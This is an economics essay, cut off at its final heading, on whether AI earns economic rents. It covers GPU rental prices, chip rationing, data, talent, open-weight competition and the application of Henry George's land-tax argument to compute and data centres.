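The composite gives most weight to the large clouds, and it barely moved during the shortage of early 2026. Cloud companies usually set a fixed price for chips rented without a contract and change it only occasionally. By February that capacity had sold out, so the posted price was a poor measure of what a chip was worth. One-year contracts are a better guide because buyers and sellers negotiate them and most rentals by value are under contract. The one-year contract price fell by more than 40 per cent between 2023 and October 2025, to about $1.70, and then rose to $2.35 in five months.

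The only readings for later in 2026 come from other indices, which can't be joined to this series. The trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28 on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In mid-October an index of completed rentals at specialist clouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. New US rules may have contributed. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that the government moved that month to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through foreign data centres, which would leave more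 of those chips for everyone else.

Chip rental prices fell for two years, jumped, and then started to fall again. That pattern looks more like the price of shipping or memory than the rent of land in a growing city. In the spring, SemiAnalysis, which tracks chip rentals and also helps arrange them, thought prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. That was right for several months, but apparently not for the whole year.

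SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives an hourly rate of $1.55 for an H100 at a specialist cloud, based on the firm's model of what chips cost to own. If that rate covers a normal return, the economic rent on a one-year contract was roughly 15 cents an hour in October 2025 and 80 cents in March 2026. Over a year of constant use, 80 cents an hour comes to about $7,000 a chip.

Contracts of different lengths also give some idea of how long buyers and sellers expect the shortage to last. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the yearly price of a megawatt of AI data centre, chips included:

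| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| 3 years | over $20 million |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| Cost of building, spread over 5 years | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |

A five-year contract near the top of the range pays $18.5 million a year, or $92.5 million in total. If the first year is worth the short-term price of $40 million, the other four are worth about $13 million each, not far above the cost of building. So the parties seem to expect most of the rent to disappear within a year or two. The calculation somewhat overstates the expected fall, because some of the long contracts date from before the worst of the shortage, and because owners accept less for a long commitment that banks will lend against. Still, a landlord who expected a permanent shortage of land would have no reason to offer a long lease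 at less than half the annual rent of a short one.

The exchange operator CME has planned futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Once the contracts trade, the expected path of the rent will be public.

### Why TSMC and Nvidia don't charge more

Buyers want more chips than TSMC and Nvidia can supply. Instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply, the textbook response, the two companies have mostly kept prices lower and decided who gets the chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain this as an investment in which the companies give up revenue now to build a larger market later.

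A supplier can earn more over time by charging less than buyers would pay. Suppose it can make 100 chips this year at a cost of 10 each, and buyers would pay 40. If it charges 40, its profit is 3,000, but some customers fail or switch to a rival's chips, and next year it sells only 100 chips at 25, for a profit of 1,500. If it charges 25 from the start, its profit this year is only 1,500, but its customers expand and buy 250 chips next year at the same price, for a profit of 3,750. Over the two years, the supplier earns 5,250 if it starts at 25 and 4,500 if it starts at 40.

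Nishball and colleagues suggested that Nvidia is also wary of competition regulators and rival chips. TSMC has a similar reason to limit what it charges for wafers, since very high prices would encourage its customers to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

The rent remains when chips are rationed, but buyers get some of it. In the example, each buyer pays 25 for a chip worth 40, so the supplier and the buyers near the front of the queue each get half of this year's rent of 3,000. SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up and subletting clusters they had rented. A tax on the chip designer's profits would miss the buyers' half of the rent.

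Rationing also lets the supplier influence who can compete. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia now requires its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips has risen to $2.8 million. That shortage comes from export controls as well as limited production. We can't predict how long it will last from factory lead times, because a government can lift the controls in a day or keep them for decades.

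### If compute did most of the work

Some economists expect compute to become far more important than land ever was. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. In his model, the economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without more "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality.

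As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so any essential task that only people did would hold back everything else, and it would soon be worth using compute to automate it. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

Once that has happened, and leaving aside whatever supplementary work people still do alone, output follows a simple formula:

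Output = A × (compute + human compute)

"Human compute" is the amount of compute it would take to replace what people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Output is A times the sum of human and actual compute, so each extra unit adds the same amount however much there already is. Suppose A is 1, human compute is 100 and actual compute is 900. Output is 1,000, and workers earn 100 of it, or 10 per cent. If actual compute grows to 9,900, output is 10,000 and workers still earn 100, or 1 per cent. Wages don't fall to zero, because each worker still saves compute that would be useful elsewhere, but as compute grows, labour's share of income tends to zero and compute's share tends to one.

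On Restrepo's figures, this seems a long way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person takes as much computing capacity as a brain has, then even on the lower figure, matching eight billion people would take about 80,000 times the world's present capacity. Compute would have to double about 16 times before it earned as much as labour, or 23 times on the higher figure. It would happen sooner if AI systems needed less compute than a brain.

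Compute could earn nearly all income without nearly all income being rent. Consider two economies in which compute earns 900 a year. In the first, anyone can build more machines, and there are 1,000 of them. Each earns 0.9, of which 0.5 pays for wear and running costs and 0.4 is a normal return to the investors. The rent is zero, and a heavy tax on that income would leave the economy with fewer machines. In the second, something prevents anyone from building more than 500 machines, so each earns 1.8 but still needs only 0.9 to cover its costs and the normal return. Half of the 900 is now rent, and the state could tax that half without reducing the number of machines.

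| | Machines | Income | Costs and normal return | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can build more | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Nobody can build more | 500 | 900 | 450 | 450 |

Restrepo's model can't be used to distinguish these two economies, because it assumes that compute grows and doesn't include the cost of building it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this one of their main criticisms in *Discussion*, a published response to his paper, and urge economists to model how compute is produced. The second economy doesn't require a physical limit. If only a few companies can make the machines and they choose to expand slowly, the result is a monopoly rent, even though more machines could be built.

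### What could become the fixed factor

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's results depend on AI being able to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. If it can't, one of these could become scarce and earn rent, as the best land does in Ricardo's theory.

Suppose a server earns $100 a day. Its chips cost $60 a day, including a normal return, and its power and building cost $15. The remaining $25 is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the input that is hardest to get. While chips are the scarcest input, Nvidia and its suppliers can take most of it. If chip production caught up with demand but grid connections remained scarce, cloud companies with chips they couldn't power would bid up the price of connected sites until the $25 went to the site owners.

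Energy could be the first important limit on compute. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. If their consumption then doubled five times, they would need about as much as the whole world generates today. More efficient chips would delay this, but progress in chips can slow. By one measure, performance per dollar, Thompson and colleagues show that ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.

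Better algorithms would also make computing power less scarce. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain. This is like every field yielding more grain, which in Ricardo's example cut total rent by half. But Ricardo held the demand for grain constant, whereas cheaper AI has so far led people to use much more of it.

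Even the supply of energy can grow in a way that the supply of land can't. People can build more power stations, solar panels and transmission lines, so most of the income from electricity should remain a normal return on equipment. The owners of the best places to generate it, such as a good river for hydropower, would earn rent once everyone else had to use worse ones. The same is true of minerals such as rare earths, which Thompson and colleagues give as an example of an input that AI can't make. A higher price would bring poorer deposits into use and increase recycling, often after a decade or more, and the owners of the richest deposits would earn rent because their costs are lower.

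A shop has to be near its customers, but a data centre that trains models can be almost anywhere with power and a fibre connection. Empty land is plentiful, so sites are less obviously scarce than the comparison with land suggests. The scarce things are grid connections and permission to build, which depend on decisions by utilities and governments. A government could tax the rent on connected sites, and could also reduce that rent by approving more of them.

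## Do data, talent and being early give AI companies lasting rents?

An AI developer can't earn a lasting rent from compute that its rivals can hire on the same terms, because that rent goes to whoever supplies the chips and power. The developer needs an advantage that others can't buy or copy to earn a rent of its own. That advantage might come from size, loyal customers, a lead in research, exceptional staff, exclusive data or a government's permission to sell.

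### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Korinek and Vipra explain in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) why the industry might shrink to a few large companies. Training a model is a large fixed cost. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier training had been roughly tripling every year. Adapting a finished model to a particular use costs far less, and serving one more customer costs very little. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest cost per customer. It can also spread the training cost across many markets by selling the same model for editing, travel planning and programming.

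The same costs lead to price wars when models are alike. Suppose two developers have each spent $1 billion on equally good models that cost $1 a job to run. If one charges $3, the other can take all its customers by charging $2.90. They stop undercutting each other only near $1, where neither recovers any of its $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra judged in November 2024 that the market was close to it. When they wrote their first draft a year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the time they revised it, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

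Some developers will leave the market because they can't recover their training costs, and the survivors may then be able to raise prices. How many survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of training. If customers pay $60 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, the market can support six developers. If that cost triples every year while the market only doubles, it can support four after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, it can still support six. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has since risen twelvefold in a year but was still lower than its costs.

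They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which also lost money while competing fiercely, before a few survivors began to earn monopoly rents. But the platforms tended more strongly towards monopoly, because people join a social network to reach the others on it, while a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when somebody else signs up.

### Can customers leave?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI companies will ever earn monopoly rents. Customers' software sends text to a model and receives text back, so they can switch suppliers by changing a setting. Competition from open-weight models also limits what companies can charge, even if customers might be willing to pay far more for the best model. In May 2026 a popular Chinese open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

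They add that developers have to spend whatever they earn on the next training run, and they cite the British company EMI as a warning. EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. But by 1980 the company needed a rescue because it had put all its scanner revenue into staying ahead.

Sales data suggest that buyers switch models readily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can change models by editing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of the share it loses.

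These figures exaggerate how quickly a developer loses its position. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so a frontier model still on sale a year later earned only about 8 per cent less, even though its market share was tiny by then. Developers also carry much of what they have learned into the next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this capability loses 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, far less than a single model loses. OpenRouter also attracts the customers who most want to be able to switch, and its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts.

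The evidence on prices is less favourable to Garicano and Saa-Requejo. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-weight models handled less than 30 per cent of tokens, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If customers use closed models for most tokens despite the price gap, they must be paying for something that the intelligence scores leave out, such as reliability. Open-weight models could still affect prices despite their low share. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they hold prices down mainly because customers can credibly threaten to switch to them, even if few actually do.

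Switching also has hidden costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that prompts and safety checks tuned to one model can work worse on another with equal benchmark scores. If retesting everything would cost a customer $50,000, its supplier can charge up to $50,000 more than an equally good rival before the customer has a reason to leave. But developers know this in advance and may offer discounts of up to $50,000 to win new customers. A full $50,000 discount would cancel out what the developer later gains from lock-in.

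A company that already has the customers doesn't have to offer those discounts. Google and Microsoft have added AI to office software that people were already using. If they can charge more for it as a result, the rent comes from their hold over office software, and they would earn it whichever company's model they used.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Open-weight models are currently about three months behind frontier models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Estimates vary with the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are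 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap for cybersecurity.

In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But the best open-weight models cost more than MiniMax. Mozilla found that the leading one sold for 60 per cent of the price of the leading closed model.

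The lead matters much as the difference between Ricardo's plots does. Suppose a finished job is worth $50 to a customer. An open-weight model costs $1 per job and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while the only frontier model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The frontier model adds $5 of expected value, so its developer can charge up to $6. If the model costs $2 per job to run, the developer earns $4 towards training costs, and anything left after those is rent. If a second developer matches the frontier model, competition pushes the price towards $2. If the open-weight model catches up, no one can charge more than $1, so the frontier model isn't worth running at $2 per job.

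AI itself could widen the lead if a company with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually produce a large monopoly. The best evidence so far comes from METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

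Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so AI must be speeding up researchers much more than it speeds up the models' progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates with great uncertainty that AI makes researchers perhaps ten times as fast.

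Whether this creates a lasting rent depends on how much the followers speed up too. The table shows the capability gap after a year if the leader starts three months ahead. The gap is in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Followers' pace | Capability gap | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 3 months of progress | 3 months |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 15 months of progress | 7.5 months |
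| Doubled | 1.4 times as fast | 10 months of progress | 5 months |
| Doubled | Doubled | 3 months of progress | 1.5 months |

The leading models' advantage can therefore grow even if the lag in days stays the same. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. These lags show no clear trend, but if the frontier now advances twice as fast, a three-month lag means twice as large a difference in what the models can do. The public figures also leave out stronger models that developers haven't released.

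Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. So the company seems to think it knows some things its rivals don't yet know. It is much harder to tell how long that will remain true. METR studied only one company, and Anthropic's competitors also use AI for research. They can buy access to the models Anthropic releases, although not to the ones it keeps for itself.

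### Researchers' pay

Some of the rent from a research lead goes to the researchers. Suppose a researcher would work for $1 million a year and would add $20 million to one developer's profit or $18 million to another's. If the developers bid against each other, pay will rise to at least $18 million. The researcher earns a rent of at least $17 million, and the employer keeps no more than $2 million.

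Pay at AI companies suggests that this is happening on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's pay in shares averaged $1.5 million per employee and equalled 46.2 per cent of the company's revenue. That proportion was about 26 per cent in the third quarter because revenue had grown so much. Calcalist reported that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few as much as $1 billion.

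Part of researchers' high pay compensates them for years of study and for the risk that their shares will become worthless, so not all of it is rent. High pay should attract more people into the field, though Korinek and Vipra note that training them takes years and that companies are hiring away the academics who would teach them. If AI takes over more of the research, skilled people may become less scarce, and more of the rent would stay with the companies. Until then, a tax on developers' profits does not reach the rent that goes to researchers, but income tax already does.

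### Data that nobody paid for

Frontier models learn from the writing, code and pictures of millions of people, most of whom were paid nothing for it. Developers earn a rent from this free material only if their rivals can't also get it free. Suppose a licence for all of it would cost $2 billion a year. If every developer can use it free, competition passes the saving on to customers, just as no farmer earns a rent from sunshine that falls on every field. If one developer has it free and the others must pay, prices have to cover the others' licence fees, and the developer with free access keeps $2 billion a year.

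The people who made the material get nothing in either case, so whether developers earn a rent is a separate question from whether those people deserve payment. It is also separate from whether the public deserves a share because AI rests on shared knowledge, as Senator Bernie Sanders argues.

Early AI companies may hold data that was once free to collect but no longer is. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A company that copied those sites earlier may still have the text, while a newcomer has to buy it or do without. The advantage shrinks as the text ages and as developers learn to replace data with compute by training on text written by other models.

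Some data was exclusive from the beginning. Google trains models on YouTube videos and xAI trains them on posts from X, and companies with such data have been restricting outsiders' access to it. This data is probably the most land-like advantage a developer can have, because the companies collected it while running other businesses, and the old videos and posts would still exist if a government taxed the income from using them.

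User data could also give a company lasting rents, because more users provide more conversations to learn from, which could improve the model and attract still more users. Google's lead in search grew this way, so Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that user data could prove them wrong in some fields, with coding a likely candidate. But contracts usually forbid developers from training on corporate customers' data. Each extra conversation may also improve the model less than the last. If the first million conversations improve a model by 10 points and the second million by only 2, a rival with half the data is only 2 points behind.

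American courts have put a price on very little of the data used to train AI. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, although one of them said that such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement was about 9 per cent of its revenue in a single quarter. Because the dispute was about how the company got the books, we can't infer from it what permission to train on them is worth. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool, but the judges said the case differed from those involving generative AI.

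Higher prices for data could even help the largest developers. A one-time settlement mostly reduces the profit of the company that pays it. But if every developer had to pay an annual licence fee of $2 billion, the money would go to writers, and newcomers would have another fixed cost to cover before they had any customers.

### Permission to sell

Governments have started to test some frontier models before release. Requiring approval could create a monopoly rent, as a licence for the only ferry on a river does, but it could also reduce the leaders' rents. Suppose open-weight models are 93 days behind the leader and every new frontier model has to wait 60 days for approval. If open-weight models are exempt, the leader has only 33 days on the market before they catch up. If they have to wait too, the leader keeps its 93-day lead.

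The largest rents would come from a ban on open-weight models, which a government might want because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The remaining developers would then face price competition only from one another. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Korinek and Vipra accept that making powerful models freely available may at some point be dangerous, so a government could have good reasons to restrict them even though customers would pay more. It could tax the resulting rent without weakening the restriction.

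### The case for leaving the profits alone

Defenders of high profits argue that nobody would fund risky research without the hope of a large reward. A successful developer's profit may only make up for what the others lost, as in the race between ten firms for one prize. Taxing that profit heavily could stop investors from funding the next attempt.

Zhang and colleagues strengthen this argument by estimating that the AI race attracts too little investment. A new model takes profit from rivals, which encourages developers to spend too much. But it also gives customers benefits they don't pay for, which leads developers to spend too little. In their estimate, the profit taken from rivals is three-quarters of the unpaid benefit. Suppose a model earns its developer 90, of which 75 comes from rivals, and gives customers a further 100. If the model costs 100 to develop, nobody will build it, even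 though society would gain 115 before that cost. A tax on the developer's 90 would make the underinvestment worse.

The estimate depends on a simplified model of how companies set prices, and it assumes that rivals don't change their strategies in response. It also counts only the gains of buyers and sellers, so someone who thinks a faster race is dangerous could accept the estimate and still want less investment.

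The objection applies only to the income that developers had to expect before they would do the research. It doesn't apply to profit above that level, or to profit from advantages that AI research didn't create.

| Source of a developer's profit | What a tax on it would discourage |
|---|---|
| A lead in research | Risky research, if the tax pushes the expected return below normal |
| Data bought or made for training | Buying or making more of it |
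| Data left over from another business | Very little |
| A rule that keeps rivals out | Nothing, if the rule stays in place |
| Customers gained through an older product | Very little in AI, though the hope of such a position may encourage people to create new products |

Governments could break up these advantages instead of taxing them. Korinek and Vipra suggest shared data, common technical standards and compulsory publication of research. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a page on a Georgist wiki, points out that such measures would eliminate the rent instead of collecting it. Customers would gain from lower prices, and the government would have less to tax. Compulsory publication would also raise the same objection as a tax, because developers would have less reason to fund research if they had to publish their discoveries.

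OpenAI and Anthropic probably have little income now that a government could tax without discouraging innovation. They are losing money, they have no older business to supply data or customers, and their main advantage is their research. Google has more such income, but its accounts don't separate it from the return on its research. The situation would change if AI-driven research put OpenAI or Anthropic years ahead, because that company's profits could then far exceed what investors had needed to expect in order to fund it.

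## How far does Henry George's case for taxing land extend to AI?

Henry George, who made taxing land a popular cause, was a journalist in San Francisco during its boom. In *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, Schwartz traces George's theory to a ride through the Oakland foothills, where the price of unimproved farmland had risen more than a hundredfold in ten years because a city was growing nearby. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George proposed taxing away the whole rent of land and abolishing every other tax. He argued that this would be both efficient and just, but a tax on AI could be one without being the other.

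George argued that a land tax is efficient because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. His example was Egypt, where farmers cut down their date trees when the trees were taxed, but a tax of twice the amount on the land had no such effect. He also expected a land tax to increase production, because owners who held plots idle in the hope of a higher price would have to use them or sell.

George's moral argument starts from the principle that people own what they make. Nobody made the land, and a site is valuable because of the people who live and work around it. If the population scattered, the land at the centre of a city would be worth nothing. George concluded that a community takes back value it created when it taxes away land rent, and that owners should keep all the income from buildings and other improvements.

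### A site and a server

A site that rents for $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 to investors who want a 5 per cent return. If the government takes 80 per cent of the rent, the owner keeps $2,000 a year and the price falls to $40,000. The site is still there, its tenant still pays $10,000, and anyone who buys it at the new price earns 5 per cent. The whole loss of $160,000 falls on the person who owned the site when the government announced the tax.

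Suppose a server also earns $10,000 a year after running costs, but lasts only five years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth about $43,300, and a new server costs the same.

| | Site | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income before tax | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Value before tax | $200,000 | $43,300 |
| Cost of making another | Nobody can | $43,300 |
| Value after an 80 per cent tax on the income | $40,000 | $8,700 |
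| Effect on supply | None | Nobody replaces old servers |

As with Marshall's printing presses, existing servers keep running, but nobody will pay $43,300 for a new server worth $8,700, so the number of servers falls as old ones wear out. The rental price then rises until a new server can again earn $10,000 after tax, which requires $50,000 before tax. Remaining customers pay five times as much, and the others stop renting. A tax that let owners deduct the server's cost would do much less harm.

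Most land taxes are a percentage of the land's price, not its rent. If the rent is R, the interest rate is r and the yearly tax rate on the price is τ, the price is:

P = R / (r + τ)

If r is 5 per cent, a yearly tax of 20 per cent on the price results in a price of $10,000 / (0.05 + 0.20), or $40,000, so it is equivalent to the 80 per cent tax on rent.

### What happened in Denmark

Denmark has taxed land since 1926, and a reform in 2007 created something close to an experiment. The government merged most of the 270 municipalities, leaving 98, and each merged municipality had to adopt a single land tax rate. *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) found that the rate rose in 139 areas, by an average of 0.34 per cent of land value, and fell in 105, by an average of 0.26 per cent. House prices in the two groups were almost the same in 2003, but by 2007 houses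 were 78,000 kroner cheaper where the tax had gone up.

That is roughly what the theory predicts. If land makes up 30 per cent of the value of a house worth 1.6 million kroner, a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the land tax rate costs 2,880 kroner a year. At an interest rate of 3.5 per cent, paying that for ever is equivalent to paying about 82,000 kroner today. After controlling for other influences, Høj and colleagues concluded that prices had adjusted by the full value of the change in future taxes, so the owners at the time of the reform bore all of it.

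Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on house prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes, up to 2019, in neighbouring areas whose tax rates had changed by different amounts. If buyers discount the future at 3.4 per cent a year, an extra tax of 0.1 per cent of a home's value should lower its price by about 3 per cent, but their estimates rule out a fall of more than about 1.2 per cent. They could reproduce the earlier result with a similar method, but it disappeared when they removed holiday homes and allowed for the number of them in each area. Prices in areas with many holiday homes had been moving differently anyway.

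That seems a good reason to prefer the later finding, though its explanation is less certain. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that Danish rent controls let landlords pass the tax on to tenants. But they also found no price effect for single-family houses, which are mostly owner-occupied, so rent control can't be the whole explanation.

The results of the reform fit the efficiency argument better than the theory about who pays. Higher land taxes did not reduce housebuilding over nine years. They also did not lead owners to build on empty plots, which counts against George's hope that a land tax would bring idle land into use. But the tax changes were small, and a tax that took most of the rent might have more effect.

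### Moving other taxes onto land

The largest promised gains from a land tax come from the taxes it could replace. *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* (Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues, 2021) models an increase in the US tax on land values from 0.55 to 5.55 per cent a year, phased in over 20 years. The revenue pays for cutting tax rates by 28 percentage points on income from capital and 10 points on income from work. Output in the model ends up 14.8 per cent higher. A wealth tax that raises the same revenue from both land and capital increases output by only 6.9 per cent, because it discourages people from building up capital.

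These results come from a model and depend partly on land making up about half the value of the country's physical assets. When Kumhof and colleagues reduced land's share to 40 per cent, the gain in output fell only to 13.4 per cent. Landowners could still lose heavily. With unchanged rents and a 5 per cent interest rate, the price formula implies that land would lose nearly half its value. Many owners have borrowed against their land, which is one reason for introducing the tax slowly.

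The government also has to work out what land is worth without the buildings on it. In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet collected estimates of the value of all US land in 2020, which ranged from $19 trillion to $65 trillion. Some researchers subtract the depreciated cost of the buildings from the price of the whole property, while others start from sales of vacant plots. Doucet, a Georgist, thinks the subtraction method understates land values.

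Valuing a single plot can be easier than valuing a country. Doucet compared an empty lot in San Francisco with the house next door and estimated that land made up about three-quarters of the house's value. Denmark assesses every plot using sales data and valuers' judgement. But Goodwin-Hawkins (2026), who tested valuation methods for a possible land tax in Wales, notes that few places have such a tax, especially among rich countries, and that there is little evidence on how it works in practice.

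### The Henry George theorem

In the 1970s Joseph Stiglitz and other economists showed that, under certain conditions, a city's total land rent equals the cost of its public goods. Suppose a town needs a harbour that costs $1 billion a year however many people live there. A larger population spreads the cost but crowds the land, so each additional thousand residents lowers output per person by $100.

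| Population | Output per person | Harbour cost per person | Left per person | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $55,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $0.25 billion |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $1 billion |
| 200,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $4 billion |

People are best off in a town of 100,000, and there the land rent is exactly enough to pay for the harbour. To see why, call the population N, the town's output Y and the cost of the harbour G. If residents share everything equally, each has (Y − G)/N. This is largest when one more resident would add exactly as much output as each resident already receives:

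Y′ = (Y − G)/N, which rearranges to Y − N × Y′ = G

Employers pay each worker what the last worker adds to output, Y′. The output left after paying all N workers is the land rent, which equals G by the equation.

The result holds only if the population is at its best size, residents are alike and free to move, and the harbour costs the same however many people use it. In the table, the smaller town's rent pays for a quarter of the harbour and the larger town's pays for it four times over. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Doucet quotes, accepts that urban economics supports using land taxes to finance the growth of cities, but doubts that these taxes could raise enough for a modern welfare state.

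Like building the harbour, training an AI model costs the same however many people use it. But with enough compute, an extra user doesn't crowd the others, so there is no best number of users at which the theorem would apply. The users also live all over the world, so there is no reason to expect any city's land rent to match the cost of training. The theorem is more useful for local spending, such as a public power line that makes nearby sites attractive for data centres.

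### Taxing the land under data centres

Suppose a field earns $100,000 a year. Its owner spends $30 million on a grid connection, and a data-centre company then offers $5 million a year for the site. At 5 per cent, the connection has to earn $1.5 million a year to be worth building (ignoring wear), so the remaining $3.5 million is economic rent. If the government treats the whole $5 million as land rent and takes 80 per cent, the owner keeps only $1 million, and nobody will pay for the next connection. If it takes 80 per cent of the $3.5 million, it collects $2.8 million and the connection is still worth building.

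A well-designed land tax shouldn't drive data centres away. A company choosing between two equally good sites won't pay more in total for the taxed one, so the landowner has to accept a lower rent. But a company can avoid a tax on servers by putting them somewhere else.

Land, however, is a small part of the business. A 100-megawatt data centre with its chips costs around $1 billion a year over five years, based on figures from Cape Fear Advisors. The $3.5 million rent in the example is about a third of 1 per cent of that. For now, a land tax would miss most of the rent from AI, though the site's share could grow many times over if grid connections became scarcer than chips.

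### Could land gain most from AI?

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models machines that can do any work a person can. If 100 workers earn $10 an hour and an extra machine lowers the wage to $9.95, the workers together lose $5 an hour, which goes to the owners of whatever the workers and machines need, such as land or buildings.

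Over time, people can build more machines and buildings, but not more land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that whatever people cannot make more of eventually limits growth, and that its owners "absorb all the rents". Workers could become poorer in real terms, partly because they would compete with rich people for places to live.

A tax on land could reverse that outcome. Suppose that before AI, workers earn 80 and landowners 20. After AI, workers earn 60 and landowners 70, net of the cost of the machines. If the government takes half the land rent and gives it to workers, they have 95 and landowners have 35, so both groups are better off than before AI. Because the supply of land is fixed, the tax doesn't reduce output.

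Whether land gains this much depends on how easily other things can replace it. In the model, land's share of income grows if extra machines and buildings are poor substitutes for land. In the twentieth century, cars and highways brought distant land within reach of cities, and Schwartz points out that this did much of what George had wanted from his tax. AI might do the same if it makes commuting less important or tall buildings cheaper. Land also may not be the limiting factor, since energy or some mineral could be scarcer.

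Korinek and Stiglitz also want to tax "innovator rents", meaning income above the cost of innovating. They expect these rents where few people have the necessary skills, or where the first company can deter rivals who know it would cut its prices if they entered. If enough equally skilled innovators can compete, expected rents fall to zero, as they did in the race between fifteen firms.

Their argument for taxing innovators is weaker than their argument for taxing land, because a tax on land cannot reduce the amount of land. They doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently had he known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is plausible, but if they have misjudged how people respond to incentives, the tax could reduce innovation.

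### Sam Altman's 2021 plan

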